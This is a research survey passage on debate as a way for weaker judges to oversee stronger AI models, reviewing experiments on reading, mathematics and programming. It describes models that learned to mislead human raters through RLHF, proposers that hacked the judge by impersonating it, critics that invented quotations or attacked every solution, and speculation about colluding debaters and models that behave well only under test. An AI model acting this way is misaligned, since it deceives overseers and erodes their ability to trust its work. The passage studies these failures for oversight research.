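Kenton and colleagues ran the most important test of how much text hidden from the judge contributes to debate's benefit. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated before four judges, three of them weaker models, on nine tasks with 128 questions each. On three tasks, only the debaters saw an article. These tasks were QuALITY, a version of GPQA (very hard science questions), and a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. On the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The table compares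 debate with the judge's unaided answers on the three article tasks and the five text tasks without an article.

| Judge | Only the debaters see the article | Everyone sees the same material |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The two middle rows are the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it had no stronger model to learn from. One result at p = 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence of a gain. On the image task, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, the difference was not significant either (p = 0.11).

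On the article tasks, every judge, including the weakest, did best when it read the article itself. This is a reason to doubt that hidden-text experiments resemble supervising a superhuman system, where the supervisor may have all the material and still be unable to answer.

Subtracting one column of the table from the other doesn't isolate the effect of having an article, because the tasks differ in other ways too. GPQA offers the closest comparison, since Kenton and colleagues used it both with and without a hidden text. However, that text was an expert's explanation of the correct answer. The liar had to find support in it for a false answer, which is probably harder than misusing a short story.

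The mixed results may also understate what debate can do. Developers train and test their models mostly on answering questions directly, and Kenton and colleagues suspected that judging a debate was an unfamiliar task. They also examined 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, none of which involved hidden text. In the logic task, 11 of the 12 errors came from the judge's own faulty reasoning, although the honest debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. The judge often had the right evidence and failed to use it, whereas in the reading debates of 2024 the usual problem was that the right evidence never reached the judge.

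The debaters' skill also mattered less when nothing was hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues gave debaters chess-style Elo scores based on how often they convinced the judge. On the article tasks, higher-rated debaters led to more accurate verdicts, as Khan and colleagues had found, but on the text tasks without an article, ratings and judge accuracy varied little between debaters. Kenton and colleagues thought skill might matter more on the article tasks because judges depend more on debaters for facts they cannot look up.

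Khan and colleagues ran into the same difficulty before they chose QuALITY. They spent a few weeks trying to improve judges' accuracy on other datasets without hiding anything from the judges, and did not succeed. One of the researchers later called this weak evidence against debate, because the attempt was short and involved no training. Still, the 88% accuracy comes from a setting the team chose after debate had failed in others.

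### Debates with nothing hidden

Two studies from 2026 don't use hidden text. In the debates run by Elasky and colleagues, a model called the proposer solves either a programming problem or a puzzle that requires inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids, then argues for its solution. A second model, the critic, reads the solution, says whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. Elasky and colleagues compare these debates with open consultancy, in which the proposer argues without a critic.

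They scored the judges by macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated precision, which is the share of those verdicts that were right, and recall, which is the share of such solutions that the judge identified. These combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The measure penalises judges who approve everything. The judge described earlier, whose blanket approval earned an accuracy of 75%, would have a macro-F1 of only 43%, because its score for "incorrect" is zero.

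| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4, not significant |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

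In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is without a critic, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of just reporting that the critic disagreed. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The researchers regard their proposal as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. They also could not fully separate the effect of these conditions from that of the models' general ability, since the most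 capable pairings were the ones that gained.

These results answer part of the objection to hidden-text experiments, because they show that a weaker judge can gain from a critic even when it has all the material. Carro and colleagues' human judges also improved with no text hidden. But the judges in the successful pairings still relied on evidence they could check, such as an input on which a program fails or a grid that the proposed rule gets wrong. Software guarantees the evidence in a reading debate, but here the judge has to check it, which is closer to what supervisors of advanced systems would have to do.

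Elasky and colleagues measured the gain over open consultancy, not over a judge that solves the problem itself, so their figures can't be compared with the 28-point gain over unaided people that Khan and colleagues found. Their critic could agree or disagree and was not assigned to mislead. Its errors were mostly failures to notice a wrong solution. Rebuttals hardly mattered, since judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases with the opening statements alone. The study therefore supports honest criticism followed by a check, but provides little evidence on whether an honest debater can beat a determined liar over several rounds.

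In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had much worse results with debate. They gave difficult multiple-choice questions to two strong models and kept the 620 on which the models disagreed and exactly one was right. In debate, each model defended its own answer for five turns before a much weaker judge. They compared this with two other methods. In double consultancy, the judge reads a case from each model, with no exchange between the models. In disagreement resolution, their own method, the models look for the step where their answers diverge, and each may adopt the other's answer.

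| Condition | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaided judge | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

With no hidden text, debate gained almost 30 points over the unaided judge, but the whole gain could have come from telling the judge which two options the experts favoured. The unaided judge had to choose among all the options. Jiang and colleagues selected the questions so that one of the experts' two answers was always right, which means a judge who tossed a coin between them would have scored 50%. The experimenters had given the judge a useful fact, much as a marked quotation does, and on average the arguments added nothing to it.

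The average combines very different results. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, accuracy after debate was 69.2% on one set of science questions and 32.6% on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions. The second figure is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so on those questions the debate led the judge away from the expert who was right.

Disagreement resolution does not test lying either. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason reliably, and they note that a fundamentally dishonest model would threaten their method as much as it would threaten debate. The two expert models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then almost always accepted their answer. Such a judge offers little protection when one expert talks the other into a falsehood. The method's accuracy is also less impressive when compared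 with that of the experts, since believing the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time.

### When a few fact checks made the judge worse

Evidence the judge can trust has helped the honest side in every experiment so far except a small one from April 2026. For that experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents, covering their states, wars and trade, and 106 questions about them. Each question came with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and answering it required several facts from the description. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened an alliance's economy relative to its rival's.

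Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, for 318 debates in all. The debaters could read the description, but the judge couldn't. No software marked the debaters' quotations, but the judge could ask another copy of the model to check a limited number of factual claims from the debate. That copy had the description and replied that the text supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it. The author ran the same debates with different numbers of checks, and with two judges. The percentages are the share of debates that the liar won.

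| Fact checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | Not run |

With two fact checks, the larger judge's wrong verdicts rose from about 6 to 30. The smaller judge had a much higher error rate without checks, and it also did worse with every number of checks tested. The author read the debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two main causes.

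In about 60% of these cases with the larger judge, the check itself went wrong. The judge picked a statement by the honest debater that was true, or true in substance, and the model with the text rejected it. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The description reported the payment and did not mention a dispute. The model should have replied that the text did not address the point, but it answered no, and the honest debater lost credibility over a minor detail.

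The second cause accounted for about 80% of the cases with the smaller judge. The judge verified a true but irrelevant claim by the liar and concluded that the liar had the better argument. Suppose the liar argues that the blockade weakened the alliance, and correctly mentions that the alliance's rival kept control of the mountain passes. A check confirms the claim about the passes, which has no bearing on whether the alliance's economy grew, but the judge now has one verified claim on the liar's side and none on the other.

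The result with twenty checks suggests that many checks reverse the damage, but 39 debates are too few to establish this. If the liar's true success rate were still 5.3%, as with five checks, there would be about a one in eight chance of seeing no successes in 39 independent debates. The result is also consistent with the 1.9% rate when the judge had no checks. The author did not run the smaller judge with twenty checks because the text of so many questions exceeded its input limit.

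### What a 1.9% failure rate implies

In the first row of that table, the larger judge had no prior information about the imaginary continents and no quotations it could trust, yet it chose correctly in 98.1% of debates. Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo judge had marked quotations and reached only 76%. The first row is as surprising as the rise below it, because if a liar can defeat an uninformed judge by making up an alternative story, as Khan and colleagues expected, the liars in this experiment should have won far more often.

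Two explanations seem likely, though the experiment tested neither. The first is that the liars may have been weak. In the published debate about the blockade, the honest debater stated that the alliance's iron output had overtaken its earlier bronze output and that the rival had lost 60% of its toll revenue. The liar called the first fact misleading and the second temporary, but did not deny either or invent a competing one. When an opponent accepts the honest side's evidence, the judge's task is easy even if the judge can verify nothing.

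The judge may also have been able to recognise the wrong answers before reading any arguments. In the same example, the correct answer contains a date and a percentage, while the wrong answer is shorter and has no figures. A judge that preferred the more specific answer would have got this question right without the debate. The published results include no condition in which the judge saw only the question and the two answers, so we can't tell how much of the 98.1% was due to the debate. Khan and colleagues included this condition, and their GPT-4-Turbo judge scored 48%, about the same as guessing.

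If either explanation is right, the experiment shows only that debate works without checkable evidence when something else already reveals the liar. The rise from 1.9% to 9.4% is more informative, because the judge, the questions and the debates stayed the same and only the number of checks changed.

### When checks inflate the result

Marked quotations inflate debate's advantage most when the comparison is a judge with no evidence. The 28-point gain that Khan and colleagues measured over unaided people includes whatever those people would have gained from reading a few well-chosen passages without a debate. Debate's lead over consultancy is less affected, because the consultant could also quote from the story. A fairer test would give the unaided judge the same number of marked passages, chosen by someone neutral.

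How the check works matters as much as whether there is one. The quotation software checked every quotation, did not misread the text and took none of the judge's attention. In the experiment with imaginary continents, the judge had to choose one or two claims to test, and the model that tested them made mistakes. Most fact-checking by people falls between these two. A check favours honesty if it tests the claim the answer depends on. If it tests a side issue, an inattentive judge may take the result as support for the whole argument, and this feature of toy experiments then makes honesty look harder rather than easier.

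Whether the help is artificial depends on what evidence supervisors will be able to check in practice. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rest on trusted sources, experimental data or simulators. Kenton and colleagues doubt that anything like the quotation tool will be available to people supervising much stronger systems. Each view fits some questions. In a dispute over what a contract requires, both sides can quote the contract and anyone can confirm the words, so the reading experiments are a fair model. But no hidden text contains a passage that settles a question about the long-term effects of an economic policy. A model may also have learned things in training that it cannot trace to any source, which would leave an honest debater with nothing to quote.

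## Does honesty still pay when debaters are trained to win?

The liars in the AI reading debates were mostly chat models instructed to defend a wrong answer. A more advanced system could be harder for the honest side to beat. It could deceive more skilfully within a debate, by choosing a falsehood that is hard to refute and keeping its story consistent under attack. Training that rewarded it whenever the judge believed it could also give it an incentive to deceive. And it could plan across debates, such as by going easy on a copy of itself or arguing honestly only when it recognises a test.

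Researchers can give a model skill and an incentive by training it to win debates. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but until 2026 most experiments applied it to models that had already finished training. A strategy that spans multiple debates is harder to create in an experiment, and none of the studies described here tested one.

### Lies that a model tells on request

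Developers train chat models to be honest, so an instruction to defend a falsehood conflicts with much of their training. There were signs of this when Khan and colleagues' models gave up and when judges saw through GPT-4's false consultancies.

Kenton and colleagues saw it again at Google DeepMind in 2026, even though they gave their model detailed instructions for cheating. They prompted it to solve a mathematics problem correctly in private, plan one subtle error, and check that the error changed the answer before writing out the false solution. At first the model made unexplained leaps or announced a final answer that its working did not support. Sometimes it revealed the deception outright, for example by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". A judge who can catch lies like these may still miss more competent ones.

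A lie that a model is told to tell may also differ in kind from a lie that training has rewarded. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to give answers that the second predicts will be rated highly.

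Nobody told the models in this study to deceive. One model answered QuALITY questions and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Before and after training, 35 paid readers with access to the story had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run.

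| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from general user preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward from ratings of QuALITY arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it failed. The evaluators did not put in less effort either, since the readers used their full three minutes in both cases and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

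After training, the reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that people found hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests, which the code passed. In one published example, a program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. This is judge hacking, or learning to win by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

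Wen and colleagues then tried a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. The method had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. On the RLHF model it did little better than guessing. A defence that works against planted deception can therefore fail against deception that arises from ordinary training. The same may be true of debate, since most tests of it have also used planted deception.

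The study had no opponent, so it doesn't show whether a critic would have exposed the errors. Three minutes is also very little time to check an answer about a long story. But the study does show that a common training method can teach a model to mislead people without any instruction to do so.

### Do models argue better for what they believe?

A debater with the wrong answer may believe it, in which case it is mistaken but not lying, and it may argue as well as its opponent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried to measure how much belief matters. They used moral dilemmas and contested questions with no answer key, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

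Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each answered 300 questions five times, and each model's most frequent answer was taken as its belief. The questions were then reworded, and those on which any model changed its answer were dropped, leaving 145. In the main debates, each model argued both sides of every question, for three turns of about 200 words, with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

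All four models earned higher Elo ratings when they defended the side they believed, which Carro and colleagues take as support for debate's central claim. But another model, GPT-5-chat, rated a debater's arguments against its own belief as clearer and more relevant than the same debater's arguments for it, without knowing which were which. The arguments against the belief also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort, which may produce more elaborate arguments, though they doubt how far this idea about people applies to AI.

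The judge's own opinions could explain both findings more simply. When different debaters argued the same question, the judge chose the side it favored most often in 84.5% of verdicts on average. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role, but they did not measure those beliefs. If the judge shared most of the debaters' moral views, a debater defending its own belief was usually defending the judge's too, and would win more often even with slightly worse arguments. The study is therefore only weak evidence that sincerity itself persuades.

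In another part of the experiment, models could choose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them. A model that read that the judge was vindictive, for instance, might choose to defend revenge. The models often switched to the judge's presumed side, though they rarely argued against their own beliefs when they had no description. They had no reward to gain and were only trying to persuade, so any advantage they had in arguing for what they believed was often not enough to keep them on that side.

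### Training both sides

In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters to win and tested whether this made the judge more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, they first trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to imitate transcripts of earlier debates. The model then debated copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see.

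At each turn, the debater under training wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the debate continued separately from each. The reward *r* for a speech was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debates that followed from it. The researchers turned the two rewards into a target probability that the first speech is better:

*P* = σ(7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

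If one speech led the judge to 80% confidence and the other to 60%, the target was σ(1.4), or about 80%. The model learned to match such targets, so a large difference in the judge's confidence changed the model more than a small one.

The debater's estimated win rate against versions of itself from other stages of training rose from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the reward did not depend on the right answer. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge without an opponent did not clearly change the judge's accuracy.

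After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while consultants quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in the consultants' second speech had already appeared in their first. The researchers then replaced the judge with GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the consultants had learned some tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained with.

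Judge accuracy rose when the debaters were trained, so the untrained debaters had made honesty look slightly harder than it was. However, the training improved both the honest debater and the liar. To find out how much a weak liar helps honesty, an experimenter would have to strengthen only the liar. Even after training, the liar was a small model that could quote only genuine passages, and its judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts.

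### Selecting the most convincing answer

Training is expensive, and its results depend on many technical settings. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper substitute called best-of-*N* selection, in which an unchanged model produces many answers and the experimenter keeps the one the judge rates highest. Increasing the number of answers has some of the effect of training harder.

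Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker open model gave the probability that the solution was right after reading each exchange. The researchers could then calculate the effect of different amounts of selection without generating new answers. If we rank *N* solutions from worst (1) to best (*N*) in the judge's view and draw *n* of them at random with replacement, the chance that the solution with rank *k* is the best one drawn is

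(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

For the judge's favourite among 50 solutions, this chance is 2% with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty. To include the critic, the calculation first gives more weight to the critiques that most damage each solution, then to the solutions that best survive them.

When the judge read only the solution, stronger selection sometimes lowered policy accuracy. On programming problems and formal proofs, the selected solutions convinced the judge more often but were right less often. On coloured-grid puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced the drop in accuracy on programs and proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. On programs and puzzles, debate also did better than a proposer with a longer thinking budget, so extra text doesn't fully explain the benefit.

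Selecting more damaging critiques did not significantly change accuracy. The benefit came almost entirely from having a critic, and an ordinary prompted critic was enough. This is a problem for the theory of debate, under which the benefit should come from competition between two improving players. But the main analysis covered only 28 problems, so small gains would have been hard to detect.

Best-of-*N* selection also misses a kind of judge hacking that training can produce. It chooses the best answer to each problem separately, so a phrase that fools the judge on one problem does not become more common on the next. A model in training can learn such a phrase from one problem and then use it on every problem.

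### A critic that learned to condemn everything

In a 2026 training experiment, two copies of Qwen3-30B debated competition mathematics, one as proposer and one as critic, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer earned a reward when the judge accepted its solution, and the critic earned one when the judge rejected it. Policy accuracy rose during training, and with this weak judge it rose more than when the proposer trained without a critic.

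At the same time, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to emphatically call almost every solution incomplete or inadequate. In the four-turn version, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same trend appeared more slowly with a stronger judge. The published curves come from one random seed, so they show that training can go this way but not how often it does.

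The proposer was able to improve while the judge got worse because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that earn more reward than the group's average. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic reduces these figures to 30% and 5%. Right solutions still earn more on average than wrong ones, so the proposer continues to learn mathematics, though the gap has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 25. If the critic wins every time, every attempt earns zero, so none beats the average and the proposer learns nothing.

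Whether honesty helps a debater win therefore depends on the debater's role. In this experiment, it helped the proposer, whose answers a user would eventually see, but the critic did better by attacking right and wrong solutions alike.

Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model had nearly mastered these problems before training. They think this is why the researchers weakened it by limiting how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues used stronger models and harder problems in their own experiment.

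### Google DeepMind's debate training

The policy, the model being trained, was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems, which resembled those in a selective American school competition. The policy started slightly below this level and soon passed it. The judge had access to everything except the players' private reasoning.

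A round of debate training had these steps:

1. The policy, as proposer, reads a problem, reasons in private and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The same policy, as critic, reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. The researchers collect eight independent verdicts.
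4. If a share *r* of the verdicts favours the proposer, the proposer earns *r* and the critic earns 1 − *r*. With six favourable verdicts out of eight, they earn 0.75 and 0.25. A critic that exceeds the word limit loses some reward.
5. Both roles update the same policy.

In a second version of debate, the proposer also wrote a rebuttal. The baseline without debate had no critic. Another run rewarded the proposer for matching the true answer, to show roughly how much the policy could learn with perfect supervision.

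| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and true answers ((74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45), but the two-point difference is small. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They combined four debate runs and three runs without a critic, and had only one run with true answers.

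They considered what happened later in training more important. After peaking, accuracy fell without a critic but stayed nearly as high with one. Developers without an answer key could not tell when to stop training, so a method that stays accurate is more useful to them than one with a slightly higher peak.

Judge performance also remained stable for much longer with debate. The researchers measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects, then

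MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

For example, a judge might review 75 right solutions and 25 wrong ones. If it accepts 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, its accuracy is 85% and its coefficient is 0.58. If it later accepts 74 right ones and 20 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 79%, but its coefficient falls to 0.34. Like macro-F1, the coefficient is low when a judge approves nearly everything.

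Slower learning may explain part of the stability. Debate training used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, so judge hacking would probably have appeared later anyway. But slow learning alone does not easily explain the higher peak, or why accuracy stayed level after it stopped rising about 40% of the way through training.

### How the proposer fooled the judge, and how a critic stopped it

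Without a critic, the proposer began writing comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these impersonations, and by 60%, almost all did. It also used confident language, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

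In one published case, a boss adds nine letters to a secretary's pile in order from 1 to 9, and the secretary always types the one on top. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon, given that letter 8 is done by lunchtime. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and be typed first. Each of the seven older letters is then either still in the pile or already typed, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders.

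But letter 9 could also arrive after the secretary has typed some of the older letters that afternoon, or it could be finished by lunch. If *k* older letters remain, letter 9 can take any of *k* + 1 places or be absent, so the correct total is the sum of C(7, *k*)(*k* + 2) for *k* from 0 to 7, which is 704. The proposer's solution included the remark "Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the critic's name in the prompts, but no critic took part. The judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted 128.

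In the debate runs, the proposer did not develop the same habits, though it still took shortcuts. One critique, written under a 100-word limit, helped in the way the theory of debate expects, by reducing a long solution to one claim that a weaker judge can check. The proposer had found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a cubic equation had three positive solutions at the lowest value it considered. The critic replied that the equation has only one real solution there, so the supposed minimum can't occur. The judge ruled against the proposer.

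The critic did not always argue well. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. With such complaints it occasionally won some of the eight verdicts, but seldom a majority.

### When the critic hacked the judge instead

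The stable results depended on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge gave too much weight to long arguments. Kenton and colleagues conclude that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

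The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic responded by inventing quotations from the proposer's solution, falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem, and writing in bold and capital letters. The judge was easily swayed, even though it had the real solution and could have checked every quotation.

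| Judge | Players | Late behaviour | Judge performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Proposer alone | Impersonates the judge and an opponent | Falls steadily |
| Standard | Proposer and critic with a word limit | Critic finds real gaps and quibbles about wording | Stable for much longer |
| Standard | Proposer and critic without a word limit | Critic writes at length | Critic wins almost every time |
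| Weakened | Proposer and critic | Critic invents quotations | Less robust than with the standard judge |
| Weakened | Proposer, critic and rebuttal | Both sides use emphatic language | More stable than without a rebuttal |

With a rebuttal, the weakened judge focused more on the mathematics, and policy accuracy was nearly as high as in ordinary debate with the standard judge. The rebuttal let the proposer point out a false quotation, but the proposer also learned to write in capital letters and accuse the critic. The rebuttal improved the verdicts without making the players more honest. Adding a rebuttal brought no further gain with the standard judge.

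The researchers also tested whether the critic could learn to be useful if its reward depended on the truth. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade for the critic to learn much from it. An honest critic can thus identify the correct verdict and still struggle to convince the judge.

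### Telling the players to cheat

The detailed cheating prompt described earlier was part of a test of whether training would overcome instructions to cheat. Without changing the rewards, the researchers told the proposer to give a convincing wrong answer and, in some runs with the weakened judge, told the critic to defend wrong solutions and invent flaws in right ones.

With the cheating prompts, accuracy began much lower, but in each version it recovered to roughly the same peak as without them. Late in training, the proposer ignored the prompts and solved the problems. When it followed a prompt, it gave a wrong answer, which the judge was more likely to reject. Correct solutions usually received more reward, so training reinforced them. With the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer learned to ignore the prompt after about 20% of the training steps, then began to hack the judge.

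Training did not correct the prompted critic in the same way. The critic kept fabricating arithmetic errors, and the weakened judge kept accepting them. The prompt told the critic to invent flaws in correct solutions, but its ordinary reward also encouraged this, so training did not discourage the behavior.

Training also overrode an instruction to be honest. The standard prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" and instructed it to confirm correct solutions. Another prompt instructed it to find the strongest evidence against every solution. By the end of training, the critics were equally adversarial under both prompts. The reward trained out whatever conflicted with winning, which for the proposer happened to be lying. If the judge had preferred wrong answers, the same training would have taught the proposer to give them.

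Kenton and colleagues call prompted misalignment "a relatively mild stress test" and leave learned misbehaviour to future work. A model prompted to misbehave has never been rewarded for following that instruction. Wen and colleagues used a harder case for their lie detector, a model with a hidden trigger that had learned in training to misbehave only under certain conditions. Debate training might never set off the trigger, in which case there would be no misbehaviour to correct.

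### Was it the training or the word limit?

One reading of the DeepMind results is that training protects honesty, because a critic that improves alongside the proposer keeps exposing the proposer's tricks. The other is that the word limit protected it, by denying the critic its most effective way of misleading the judge. The limit clearly mattered, since the critic dominated without it. But restricting a player was not enough in one run without a critic, where the proposer had to write its solution in numbered steps of limited length. That run reached a lower peak than the ordinary version and then declined faster.

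The evidence suggests that both parts are necessary, at least with this judge. It isn't conclusive, because limiting a critique to 150 words and cutting a solution into short steps are different restrictions, and the runs without a word limit were preliminary. A fuller experiment would train with and without a critic, test each setup with and without the same restriction, and use one learning rate for all runs.

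It is also uncertain whether the critic has to improve during training. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that training both the proposer and the critic was essential. Arcadia Alignment, however, found that a fixed critic provided nearly all of the benefit. The methods may explain the difference, because a proposer in training has thousands of rounds to learn what a fixed critic overlooks, while best-of-*N* selection starts over with each problem.

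The word limit artificially helps the proposer and the judge, but not honest players in general. An honest critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The limit matters little when a flaw can be explained in a few sentences, but on harder problems it could stop honest critics as well as dishonest ones from making their case.

### Strategies that extend across debates

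The simplest strategy across debates is to use one trick on every question. When Kenton and colleagues trained a policy on only a fifth of their problems, its mathematical skill carried over to new problems much less well, but its ability to please the judge suffered less. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on all questions, whereas much mathematical skill applies only to certain kinds of problem. If so, a model could learn a trick from a few problems where the judge is easy to fool, then use it widely.

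Collusion would require coordination between the players. Suppose the critic doesn't point out errors because the proposer is a copy of itself. It then gives up reward in each debate, so training should favour any attempt in which it does point them out. The DeepMind critic's early concessions disappeared in this way, but they were a habit rather than a deliberate strategy. If a critic never pointed out errors, there would be no such attempts for training to reinforce.

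Elasky and colleagues point out that Buhl and colleagues' 2025 safety case for debate, which outlines how debate training could help produce honest systems, also relies on assumptions about exploration and convergence. Exploration means that the models try enough alternatives to find the better ones, and convergence means that training settles close to its intended result. Two colluding debaters could violate the exploration assumption while every transcript looked like an ordinary debate.

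A model that behaved well only when tested would be even harder to detect. Users would normally take the proposer's answer without a debate, so a model might answer honestly only when it expected a critic and a judge. The DeepMind team measured accuracy on problems the policy had not trained on, but these came from the same collection as the training problems, so a good score would not rule out such a model.

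## What happens when an argument is too long to check?

In most of the debates described so far, a short quotation or critique could expose the wrong answer. A more advanced system may support its answer with thousands of steps, more than any judge could read. Irving and colleagues expected this when they proposed debate, and argued that the judge doesn't need to read the whole argument because two strong debaters will narrow their dispute to a single step that the judge can check. This works only if the honest debater can tell where the error is, and short toy debates hardly test whether it can.

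### How halving shortens a debate

According to Irving and colleagues, most long arguments are long because they have many branches. A debater has to defend only the branch that the opponent attacks, so the judge can ignore the others. Other arguments are long because each step builds on the one before. A debater can state what holds halfway through such an argument, and the opponent then chooses which half to dispute. Each choice halves the chain, so ten choices reduce 1,024 steps to one.

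In the prime-counting example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

| Round | Alice's counts | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 primes in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 1 prime in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 1 prime in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
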